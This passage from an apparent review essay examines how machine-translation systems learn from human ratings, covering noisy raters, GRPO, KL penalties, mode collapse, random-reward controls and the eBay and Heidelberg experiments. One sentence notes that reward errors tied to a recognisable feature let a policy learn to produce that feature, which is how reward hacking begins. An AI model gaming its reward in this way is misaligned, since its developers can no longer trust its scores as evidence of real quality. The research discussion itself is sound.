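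Li, Jiang and colleagues proved that averaging the reward over everyone who replied leaves the expected update unchanged, provided the scale of the updates is fixed, and never increases the variance. Their practical method rewards a title if anyone named it, much like giving full marks to every acceptable translation. This changes the objective, because a title that one person named counts as much as one that everybody named. In ten comparisons, the method needed 25% to 53% as many training steps to reach the score that the older method reached after 2,000. When they trained both methods until neither improved, the differences were usually small. The results fit the theory that variance from respondents mainly slows training. But pooling requires several opinions about the same input, and most translations in WMT's 2026 data have only one rating.

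### Simulated raters

In 2017, Nguyen and colleagues used simulation to test unreliable ratings. They trained German–English and Chinese–English systems on TED talks. Each system then translated about 165,000 sentences once and received one simulated rating per translation. The undistorted rating was the translation's BLEU score against a reference translation. A second network predicted the expected rating, which served as the baseline. With undistorted ratings, the average sentence score rose by 2.82 BLEU points for German and 1.08 for Chinese.

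They then distorted the ratings in three ways. For coarse ratings, they rounded the score to one of a few levels. For variable ratings, they added normally distributed noise, fitted to the scores that Mechanical Turk workers had given 7,200 translations. The noise had a standard deviation of about 33 points out of 100 for a translation with a true score of 50, but about 7 for one with a score of 90. For skewed ratings, they raised the score to a power. A power of 4 represents a very harsh rater, who turns a score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 into about 0.008.

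| Distortion | Effect on the improvement |
|---|---|
| Coarse | None with six or more levels, and some improvement even with two |
| Variable | None at a fifth of human variance, about 30% lost at full human variance |
| Skewed | At most 10% lost for most settings, up to 35% for the harshest rater |

In the simulation by Nguyen and colleagues, the system kept 70% of its improvement when trained with one noisy rating per sentence. The 30% loss is too large to support their claims that the method is robust and that its results "do not significantly degrade" under realistic noise. But the system handled noise better than the 2020 overview by Kreutzer and colleagues implies when it cites the simulation to illustrate "how badly" translation systems can handle human-level noise. The derivation above also suggests that longer training would recover some of the loss, because the noise doesn't change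 the average update.

The more serious limitation is that the simulation began with a well-defined reward. The Mechanical Turk workers must have differed in leniency and taste, but the simulation treated all their differences as random noise, drawn anew for every rating. It made raters harsh by raising scores to a power, which preserves the order of the scores, so the harsh raters still had the same tastes. If a reference contains "prime minister", BLEU scores that phrase higher than "head of government", and so do the simulated raters on average. Real raters may never agree on which is better. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that real noise probably depends on the input, and suggested modelling individual raters' preferences in later work.

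### Dividing by the spread of a group

Many current systems use a different update, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It draws several translations of the same input and compares each reward with the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. The *advantage* $A_i$ replaces $R - b$ in the update. In *Mending the Holes*, for instance, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) train translation systems this way with groups of eight. GRPO needs more than bandit feedback, because every translation in the group needs a reward. Few readers would rate eight versions of a sentence, so a model usually supplies the rewards.

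If one person rates the whole group, subtracting the group's mean removes that person's leniency exactly. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier when the translations are equally good. Suppose four acceptable translations are all worth 0.90, but small inconsistencies produce ratings of 0.88, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.90. Another group contains a dreadful translation, an excellent one and two mediocre ones, rated 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both groups have the same rewards, about −1.4, 1.4, 0 and 0, so the inconsistencies affect training as strongly as real differences in quality.

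| | Ratings | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally good translations | 0.88, 0.92, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.014 | −1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 |
| Four very different translations | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.283 | −1.41, 1.41, 0, 0 |

GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases, although the first group contains nothing to learn. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that the minimum variance of an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the true rewards. Inputs with many equally good translations therefore tend to get the noisiest updates.

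Identical ratings avoid the problem, since all the advantages are then zero. A coarse scale makes identical ratings more common, because four good translations may all get five stars. But if one of them gets four stars and the others get five, its advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had got one star.

Dividing rewards by their spread can also change which translation training favors on average. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a model to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes. Each outcome determined the rewards of a whole group of predictions. GRPO drove the predictions to the lowest available value when the true probability was below one half, and to the highest when it was above. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. The spread of the rewards depended on the outcome, so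 the division weighted the outcomes differently.

In translation, the choice of rater can have the same effect as the random outcome. In the earlier example, two of three raters preferred translation A, but B had the higher mean rating. Suppose the system shows both translations to one of these raters, chosen at random. Dividing by the spread, like standardising, reduces the rater's opinion to +1 for the preferred translation and −1 for the other, so A has an average advantage of +1/3 and the policy moves towards it. Without the division, the policy would move towards B. A developer who chooses GRPO may therefore unintentionally replace the mean rating with something closer to a majority vote.

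*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the division by the standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, also drop it because it amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. But dividing helped in experiments with a small model by Li, Jiang and colleagues, who calculated that with groups of eight and yes-or-no rewards, the largest nonzero standard deviation is only about 1.5 times the smallest. Dividing is riskier when the rewards are averaged opinions. If no other list in the group scored, a list with a title that only one of 40 people named could get the same advantage as a list with a title all 40 had named.

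### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

Developers often penalise a policy for moving away from the one it started from, $\pi_0$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, under the condition that the probabilities add up to 1, gives $\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant. The solution is therefore

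$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With the penalty, two translations with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities they had at the start, but small errors in the rewards can change these greatly. Suppose the starting policy gives "PM" and "head of government" equal probability, and the population likes them equally, but the respondents' average ratings differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a fifth of a star on a five-star scale. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the higher-rated translation becomes $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, times as probable as the other, which gives it about 62% of their combined probability. At 0.01, the ratio is $e^5$, or about 148, and the higher-rated translation gets 99%.

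Two acceptable translations can get different average ratings because the respondents' tastes are unrepresentative, or by chance if the developer collects one set of ratings and keeps reusing it. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, each translation needs about 50 ratings to reduce the typical chance difference between two averages to a fifth of a star.

A weight of 0.01 is realistic, and Liu, Ouyang and colleagues use it. They combine it with GRPO, which measures reward gaps relative to the spread of rewards in the group. If a large group contained only the two translations in equal numbers, their advantages would be −1 and +1 however small the gap was. Even a difference of 0.001 could then lead the policy to produce one of them almost every time if training continued long enough. Actual groups also contain better and worse translations, and training usually stops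 before the policy reaches its optimum, so the effect should normally be weaker.

A heavier penalty limits the damage, but it applies whether a gap is spurious or real, so it also holds back real improvements. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several penalty weights on a small language model. At a weight of 0.3, the model kept nearly all the variety of its solutions on a meal-planning task and still produced a correct one within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On a mathematical task, the success rate was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions.

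The penalty also makes random errors more costly. For yes-or-no ratings, let $\rho^-$ be the share of acceptable translations that people wrongly reject, and $\rho^+$ the share of unacceptable ones they wrongly accept. The average rating is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

where $r^*$ is the correct verdict, 0 or 1. With 20% wrong rejections and 10% wrong acceptances, the gap between acceptable and unacceptable translations shrinks from 1 to 0.7. Without a penalty, the best policy is still the same. With one, the reward is weaker relative to the penalty, so the policy stays closer to where it began. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that such errors lower the final success rate of GRPO with a KL penalty. They proposed estimating the two error rates and correcting the update accordingly.

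The correction assumes a deterministic true reward that "perfectly reflects human preference". It could help when raters overlook a missing sentence, but an error rate has no meaning when one reader accepts "PM", another rejects it, and neither is mistaken.

Evidence from mathematics and programming, where correct answers do exist, broadly supports the distinction between random and systematic errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though they lowered final accuracy when training had a fixed budget or a KL penalty. In one experiment, a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Errors tied to a recognisable feature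 of the answer generally did more damage, because a policy can learn to produce that feature, which is how reward hacking begins. A policy can learn a taste that respondents share just as well, although such a taste isn't an error.

### Equal rewards and lost translations

Even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee that a policy keeps all its acceptable translations. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a policy with a separate score for each possible output. If $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the policy's average reward, then during training

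$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

If two outputs are equally good and better than average, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are equal and positive. The more probable output then becomes even more probable relative to the other, only because the policy produces it more often.

The opening example had probabilities of 50% for "Heavy thunderstorm over the capital", 30% for "Violent storm over the capital" and 20% for "Heavy weather about the main city". Suppose all raters now give the first two full marks and the third nothing. Solving the equations for these values shows that when the third translation has fallen to 1%, the first has risen to 78% and the second has fallen to 21%, even though every rater gave the second full marks.

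Such collapse is not inevitable when training uses a KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. The optimum then keeps the first two translations at their original ratio of five to three. The drift also slows as the bad translation disappears, because the good ones are then hardly better than average. But a policy may be unable to represent that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained very simple language models with yes-or-no rewards and a penalty weight of 0.02. Their output was 99.6% valid but had very little variety.

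Larger models lose variety too. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 language model, with GRPO and a reward model. Training reduced the average number of meaningfully different answers on a test of open-ended requests from 5.28 to 2.08, although a judge model preferred the trained system's answers more often on another test. When they multiplied each reward by a measure of how much the answer differed from the others, the average rose to 5.49 and the quality scores improved further.

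This remedy would be hard to use for translation because the measure of difference compares meanings, and good translations of a sentence all have roughly the same meaning. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the output's frequency in the group, but eight translations of a long sentence may all differ by a word or two, which gives them equal frequencies. There is also little direct evidence on translation. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made a translation model's reasoning repetitive, with an average similarity of 0.89 between reasoning texts, compared with 0.51 for the paper's method. It measured the reasoning that preceded the translations, which could vary more or less than the translations.

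If a policy stops producing some acceptable translations during training, it gets no further ratings for them. If the early respondents preferred "PM", later ones may never see "head of government". This loss doesn't matter to a reader who wants only one good translation, but it can make the system's writing as a whole less natural, since it will use the same phrase every time.

### Do the rewards cause the gains?

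Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned the assumption made so far that policies improve because they learn from their rewards. They trained a German–English system with a reward based on BLEU, and its test-set score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every output a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

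A constant reward should have no effect on average, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not change the average update. But most individual updates can still go in the same direction. If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.9, it draws that word about nine times in ten and raises its score slightly each time. Drawing a different word the tenth time should lower the score by nine times as much, cancelling the increases. But with a large vocabulary and few draws in any given context, the policy may rarely draw the unlikely words. It then concentrates more sharply on words it already favoured, which Choshen and colleagues call the *peakiness effect*. They suspected that this explained the gain in BLEU, especially since subtracting a baseline, which normally helps, stopped their system from learning.

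Choshen and colleagues also simulated how quickly a policy could learn to prefer the right word. It succeeded within 100,000 steps only if that word was already the second most probable. In about half the cases where their real system ranked another word first, the right word was in fourth place or lower. They concluded that reinforcement learning would help only systems that were already nearly correct. But they assumed that the reference word was the only right one at each position. When many translations are acceptable, some of the words they counted as wrong may have begun good alternatives.

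Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with two sets of experiments. In one, they trained a system further on the same TED talks it had already learned from. In the other, they took a system trained on other text and adapted it to the talks. All the rewards except the constant one used BLEU.

| Training | Familiar talks | New kind of text |
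|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Five sampled translations per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On familiar text, informative rewards improved translation by at most about half a point, so a constant reward could easily look just as good. On the new kind of text, they improved it by up to 6.7 points, while a constant reward brought no notable improvement even after Kiegeland and Kreutzer lowered the learning rate. The constant reward also increased peakiness more than most of the informative rewards did, so peakiness can't explain the improvement. The baseline also helped, contrary to what Choshen and colleagues had found, because it allowed updates away from poor translations.

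The reply is convincing on its main point, that rewards can produce large gains when the system has something to learn from them, but it doesn't refute the original result for a system with little left to learn. Both studies, like the 2017 simulation, used rewards calculated from reference translations, so neither showed that a policy can learn from human ratings.

The same question has returned with newer models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards noticeably raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but barely changed or even lowered those of Llama 3.1 8B. It attributes the gains to test problems that had leaked into the Qwen model's training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that random rewards mainly change how concentrated the policy is, which resembles the peakiness effect. According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training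 with random rewards can make the starting model's existing abilities more usable. These explanations are compatible, and in all of them a score can rise even though the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. An improvement after training on human ratings is therefore weak evidence that the ratings caused it, unless the experiment compares them with uninformative ratings, such as the randomised ones used as a control at eBay.

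## Training on real human ratings: the eBay and Heidelberg experiments

In 2018, two studies went beyond simulated rewards and trained translation systems on ratings from people. One used star ratings from eBay shoppers, which were no more useful than random numbers. The other used the Heidelberg students' ratings and improved its system slightly.

### Shoppers' stars

eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish. A visitor who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original, five stars and a request to rate the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, gathered 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, and the researchers averaged those. Some 58% of the titles had a perfect five.

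To check the ratings, three bilingual experts rated a balanced sample of 1,000 titles. Unlike the shoppers, they had written instructions. A translated title could get four or five stars only if it contained all the information in the original. Even so, the experts hardly agreed with one another (kappa 0.12), and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05).

These figures look slightly worse than they are. This version of kappa ignores the order of the stars, so a disagreement between four and five stars counts as much as one between one and five. And if the experts' own ratings are erratic, nothing can correlate strongly with their average. But the correlation should at least have been positive if both groups had been judging the same quality with any success.

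One published example is a title for bean seeds in three colours, "yellow Berggold, purple King and green Top Crop". Shoppers gave its translation one star, while the experts gave it 4.66 on average. The researchers present this as a strong disagreement, but the shoppers may have been right. The Spanish translation leaves "Bean Bush" in English and moves "King" to the end, which turns the varieties Purple King and Top Crop into "purple and green Top Crop King". A gardener would notice these errors, and under the experts' instructions the translation should have lost a star or two.

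Another three people said whether they agreed with each of 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. By majority vote, they agreed with 42.3%. They tended to accept high ratings and reject low ones, so mostly the low ratings seemed unrelated to the translation. The kappa among the three was 0.45, which suggests that people find it easier to judge whether a rating is reasonable than to choose one, although seeing the shopper's rating may have influenced them all in the same way.

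Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that shoppers may have been rating something other than the translation, such as the product, its photograph or the purchase as a whole. Users of a newer service had similar trouble separating the translation from everything around it. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) analysed comments about the translation feature on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. Most opinions were positive. The most common complaint was that the feature did not work, for instance because a user couldn't find the translation, and a one-star rating from that user would not reflect the quality of any translation.

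### Learning from a log

The shoppers had rated translations from eBay's production system, but the researchers wanted to train a different system. They therefore had to train it on a log, a fixed list of inputs $x_i$, translations $y_i$ and ratings $R_i$. Companies prefer training on a log to the live loop described at the start, because they can test an updated system before users see it, and a burst of hostile ratings can't damage the system in use.

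If the old system had chosen its translations at random, with known probabilities $\mu(y \mid x)$, the log could show how well a new policy would have done:

$$\hat J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

The fraction corrects for how often the old system showed each translation. If the old system showed a translation 20% of the time and the new policy would show it 60% of the time, each rating of that translation counts three times. The correction works only if the old system had some chance of showing every translation that the new policy might produce. Commercial systems don't meet this condition because they always show the translation to which they assign the highest probability, so the log has only one translation per input.

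Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, proposed learning from such logs anyway. Since the old system was certain to show $y_i$, its probability is 1 and the fraction reduces to the new policy's probability:

$$\hat J_{\text{DPM}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \, \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

They called this *deterministic propensity matching* (DPM). *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler, 2017) formally describes a flaw in it. If all the ratings are positive, a policy can maximise the objective by giving every logged translation a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Suppose the log contains two titles with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives each logged translation a probability of 0.5. The objective is 0.25. Raising both probabilities to 1 doubles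 it to 0.5, although one translation is bad.

The remedy is to divide by the total probability of the logged translations:

$$\hat J_{\text{DPM+R}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i R_i \, \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

In the example, the objective is 0.5 both before and after the policy raises the two probabilities, so copying both translations does not improve it. Lowering the bad translation's probability to 0.1 raises the objective to about 0.77.

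The new objective can also fail, because a policy can maximise it by keeping a single top-rated translation and giving every other logged translation a probability of zero, even those rated almost as highly. The objective doesn't constrain where the freed probability goes, so it may go to worse translations that no shopper ever saw. Stopping training early limits these problems.

A more thorough solution is to fit a reward model $\hat r(x,y)$ to the log and use it to score translations that the log doesn't contain. The *doubly controlled* (DC) objective combines these estimates with the real ratings:

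$$\hat J_{\text{DC}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \big(R_i - \hat r(x_i, y_i)\big)\, \bar\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \sum_{y \in S(x_i)} \hat r(x_i, y)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x_i) \Big]$$

Here $\bar\pi_\theta$ is the policy's probability after the division above, and $S(x_i)$ is a set of possible translations, of which the eBay experiments sampled five per title. The second part trains the policy on estimated rewards. The first corrects the estimate wherever a real rating exists. (At eBay, the researchers subtracted the running average rating in the first part instead of the estimate.)

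These methods worked when the scores were dependable. Lawrence and colleagues adapted an older statistical system to German–English TED talks, using simulated ratings based on BLEU. The reweighted objective added 0.67 BLEU points on the test set, and the best version of the doubly controlled one added 2.02. A comparable method added 2.09 when the old system chose its translations at random instead, so the lack of variety in the log barely reduced the gain. This is probably because different sentences share words and phrases, so a policy can learn from one sentence that a word suits a context and apply this to another.

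Real ratings cause a problem in a log that they would not cause in a live loop. A shopper who gives an extra star because they love a new phone would presumably give it to any translation of the phone's title, so in a live loop its effect would cancel out on average. A log with one translation per title has no other translations to cancel it, so the extra star makes that translation more probable. Likewise, an unpopular product makes its translation less probable, however good the translation is. A strict rater causes the same problem. Logged learning therefore needs ratings that are comparable across products and people, which shoppers without instructions were unlikely to provide.

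### Real stars, randomised stars and no stars

The eBay system was first trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from other kinds of text, with no product titles. The table shows its scores on a test set of titles after various kinds of training. TER (translation edit rate) measures the edits needed to turn the output into a reference translation, so lower is better.

| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
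| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| DPM with real ratings | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| DPM with randomised ratings | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Doubly controlled objective | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitating all logged titles | 34.47 | 47.97 |
| Imitating only titles with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Imitating as many titles chosen at random | 34.16 | 48.12 |

DPM here includes division by the total probability, computed over small batches. Randomising the ratings made no difference to BLEU, so the method could not use any information they contained.

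The doubly controlled objective raised TER by nearly seven points, so it did worse than its BLEU score alone indicates. Its reward model's predictions correlated at only 0.12 with the shoppers' ratings on held-out titles. Even that may overstate what the model learned about translation, because it also took the English titles as input and could have been predicting which products people liked. The policy had improved according to the reward model, but Kreutzer and colleagues found that the model greatly overrated translations with major faults.

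The best results by far came from ignoring the ratings. The researchers treated the logged titles as reference translations and trained the system to reproduce them, partly by ordinary imitation and partly with a reward for similarity to them. This raised BLEU by about six points. The ratings also didn't clearly help in choosing which titles to imitate. Imitating only the five-star titles was no better than imitating all of them, and not significantly better than imitating a random selection of the same size.

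Imitation worked because eBay's production system was already good at translating product titles. Ordinary imitation of the logged titles reached 31.98 BLEU, compared with about 31.7 in a separate experiment that used reference translations for 62,162 titles. The log was valuable for its translations rather than its ratings. DPM could not benefit from this, because its division removes any general tendency to copy the log. If all the ratings were equal, its objective would be constant and the policy would learn nothing.

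The failure could also mean that the learning methods don't suit product titles. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with simulated ratings based on BLEU. DPM then reached 30.19, compared with 28.20 when they randomised the scores, and the doubly controlled objective reached 31.11. This is good evidence that the real ratings caused the failure, though the simulation was easier in other ways. The simulated log held the starting system's own translations, whereas the real log held another system's. The doubly controlled objective also used a step size a thousand times larger in the simulation than with the real ratings.

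### Rewards from searches

eBay's log contained another kind of feedback. A Spanish-speaking shopper types a search, which eBay translates into English to find matching products. It then translates their titles into Spanish, and the shopper clicks on one. Kreutzer and colleagues recorded the search and the title that the shopper clicked. They discarded cases where translation had left the search unchanged or where the product's English title had almost none of the translated search words. That left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

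They scored each title by the share of the search words that it contained. One shopper had searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The translated title contained "bicicleta" but called the lock a "cerradura", so it scored 0.5. Both words can translate "lock", but this shopper had asked for a "candado". (The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of the title instead, but that does not give the 0.5 in the paper's own example.)

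In training, each word of a sampled title earned its own reward if it matched a word in the search, with some allowance for spelling. The researchers combined this with imitation of the logged titles, because otherwise the system would have learned to produce only the search words. "Search words found" is the average share, as a percentage:

| Training | BLEU | TER | Search words found |
|---|---|---|---|
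| None (starting system) | 28.38 | 57.58 | 45.96 |
| Imitating the clicked titles | 34.39 | 47.94 | 63.21 |
| Imitation plus rewards for search words | 34.52 | 46.91 | 68.12 |

The logged titles contained 65.33% of the search words, so the system trained with rewards surpassed the one it was imitating. But nearly all of the improvement in BLEU came from imitation. The search words added 0.13 points, which was statistically significant but far too small to matter to a reader. They clearly improved only the measure that the reward was based on.

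The paper describes this as learning from implicit feedback, and clicks did decide which titles entered the data. But every title in the data had a click, so the clicks could not distinguish good translations from bad ones, and the search query did that instead. The query is a more trustworthy signal than a star rating because the shopper typed it before seeing the title, so neither the translation nor the photograph could have influenced it. It is also a narrower measure, since it shows whether the title uses the words people search with rather than how good the translation is.

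A title can pass that test and still be a poor translation. For a set of make-up brushes, the trained system learned to write "brochas", as shoppers did, but translated the cosmetic "foundation" as "fundación", a charitable institution. In a title for shoe boxes, it picked up "para" ("for") from the search and dropped the word for "women". But it correctly changed a drill's "adjuntos" (email attachments) to "accesorio". Search words measure how well a title serves a particular task, which a shop may reasonably care about more than elegant Spanish.

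The eBay study didn't test whether shoppers found products more easily with the new titles. *Contrastive Token Learning with Similarity Decay for Repetition Suppression in Machine Translation* (2024) describes a later test of that kind at Alibaba, which showed different users titles from two translation models, one trained to repeat itself less. On the Arabic site, the total value of sales was 2.96% higher with the less repetitive model. Alibaba used clicks and sales to compare finished systems, not to reward single translations.

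### Eight hundred rated translations

The Heidelberg experiment began with a German–English system that was trained on 5.9 million pairs of general sentences and scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Training it further on 153,000 reference translations of talks would have raised its score by up to seven points. Kreutzer and colleagues wanted to know how much of that improvement they could get from the students' ratings of 800 translations.

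They standardised the star ratings, averaged them for each translation and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Then they trained a reward model, a small neural network that reads the German and the English, to predict these averages with the smallest squared error. For the pairwise preferences, they used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards determines how often people choose one translation over the other:

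$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y_1)}}{e^{\hat r(y_1)} + e^{\hat r(y_2)}}$$

The reward model then replaced the raters. For each German sentence, the policy sampled five translations, the reward model scored them, and a policy gradient update followed. The researchers biased the sampling towards the most probable translations so that the policy would stay close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

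For comparison, they replaced the human judgements of the same 800 translations with simulated ones, computed by comparing each translation with a reference. The table shows the BLEU scores after training:

| Training | Human judgements | Simulated judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the 800 logged translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model fitted to pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
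| Reward model fitted to the eight most consistent raters | 28.1 | |
| Direct scores for every sampled translation | | 32.5 |

All the improvements over 27.0 are statistically significant. The reward model helped because it could score any number of new translations, whereas direct training could use only the 800 in the log.

Replacing the students' ratings with perfectly consistent scores raised the system's result only from 28.1 to 28.2 points, but using an unlimited supply of such scores instead of 800 raised it to 32.5. The shortage of ratings therefore seems to have held the system back much more than the students' inconsistency did.

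To stop the reward model from memorising the 800 ratings, the researchers added 90,000 translations of general text with simulated BLEU scores and used these for about 80% of the training batches. The "human" and "simulated" reward models thus shared most of their training data, which would make their results similar whatever the quality of the ratings. The published results include no reward model trained on the added data alone, and none trained on randomised ratings. Some of the 1.1-point gain may have come from the BLEU scores rather than from the students' ratings.

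Kiegeland and Kreutzer's later experiments with constant rewards indicate that the rewards probably contributed to the gain, but they can't separate the students' contribution from that of the added scores.

The students' inconsistency had also largely disappeared before training started, because each translation's score was an average, apparently over all 16 of them. If a single rating has reliability $a$, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings:

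$$a_k = \frac{k\,a}{1 + (k-1)\,a}$$

If we take the students' alpha of 0.28 as a rough value for $a$, the average of 16 ratings has a reliability of about 0.86. This may also explain why discarding half the raters didn't help. The remaining eight agreed much better, with an alpha of 0.51, but the average of their ratings has a reliability of 0.89, only slightly higher than the 0.86 for all 16.

In the experiment, the average rating from 16 students was about as useful for training as a BLEU score. The experiment didn't test whether one student's ratings would have been as useful, so it doesn't support the broader claim that human inconsistency doesn't matter.

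The reward models were also weak. On other talks, the correlation with TER was −0.22 for the model fitted to human ratings and −0.26 for the one fitted to simulated scores. The ideal would be −1. The corresponding models fitted to pairs both had a correlation of −0.13. These correlations may be weak partly because TER penalises good translations that differ from the reference.

Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that star ratings are easier to learn from than pairwise preferences. They were in this experiment, but the reason isn't clear. The reward model learned from either 800 rated translations or 400 pairs. The simulated preferences should have shown how well pairs work without human inconsistency, but the formula for them favored a perfect translation over a worthless one by only 73% to 27%. When two translations differed by 0.3 in BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, the preference was 57% to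 43%.

### Why the two results differ

The Heidelberg researchers blamed the eBay failure on unreliable ratings and presented their own success as evidence that reliable ones work. That is plausible, but the experiments differ in many other ways:

| | eBay | Heidelberg |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Anonymous shoppers | Students fluent in both languages |
| Task | An optional click on a product page | A study of translation quality |
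| Text | Product titles, mostly strings of keywords | Sentences from talks |
| Rated translations | 69,412 | 800, chosen to differ in quality |
| Ratings per translation | About 2 | Apparently 16 |
| Extra training for the reward model | None | 90,000 simulated scores |
| Randomised ratings as a control | Yes | No |

The number of ratings per translation may matter as much as who gave them. Even if the shoppers had been as reliable as the students, an average of two ratings would have had a reliability of only 0.44, and most titles had a single rating. But too few ratings can't fully explain the poor results. Random errors should cancel over tens of thousands of titles, as they largely did in the simulations with noisy ratings, yet the real stars gave no better results than randomised ones. The shoppers were probably also rating something besides translation quality, and more ratings of the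 same kind would only have measured that more precisely.

Instructions are another possible cause. The students also had almost none, but they knew they were judging translations and were not shopping. The eBay experts had detailed instructions and still disagreed, which suggests that titles made of keywords are hard to rate. No experiment has changed one of these conditions while holding the others fixed. The Heidelberg filter came closest to testing reliability alone. It raised agreement considerably and left BLEU at 28.1.

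People did not judge the final translations in either study. The researchers trained on human ratings because BLEU is a poor substitute for them, but then used BLEU and similar automatic scores to decide whether the training had worked.

Both results also come from systems of 2018, which were small recurrent networks that had seen little or no text of the kind they had to translate, so they could gain a lot from any examples of it. We can't use eBay's six-point gain from imitation to predict how much a current language model would gain.

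### Learning from corrections

Recent work on translation has relied more on *post-edits*, which are machine translations corrected by professional translators. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024), Berger, Exel and colleagues, including researchers at Heidelberg, cited the earlier finding that pairwise preferences were unreliable. They argued that corrections give more dependable preferences, because an editor who changes a translation knows that the new version should be better. Training on pairs of original and corrected translations moved their system towards translations like the editors', and it worked best after the system had first learned to imitate the corrections.

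A correction doesn't always mean the original was unacceptable. *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits* (Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues, 2025) uses 123,518 English–German corrections from the software company SAP. In each one, the machine used a term from the company's dictionary and the editor replaced it with another from the same dictionary. The entry for "transfer" lists 27 German translations, for goods, data, phone calls and so on.

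After imitating the corrected texts, their system used a term from the dictionary 94.4% of the time, but it chose the editor's term only 53.7% of the time. Further training that combined imitation with preferences raised this to 56.3%. Imitating only the corrected terms, without preferences, reached 56.1%, so the preferences again added little. Berger and colleagues note that editors differ in which term they choose. Part of the remaining gap is therefore probably not error, and more training on the source text could not close that part.

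*Tower+* (2025) describes a translation model that also learned from professional linguists' corrections and their choices between translations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It improved translation little or not at all over imitation, so the model's developers used a weighted variant.

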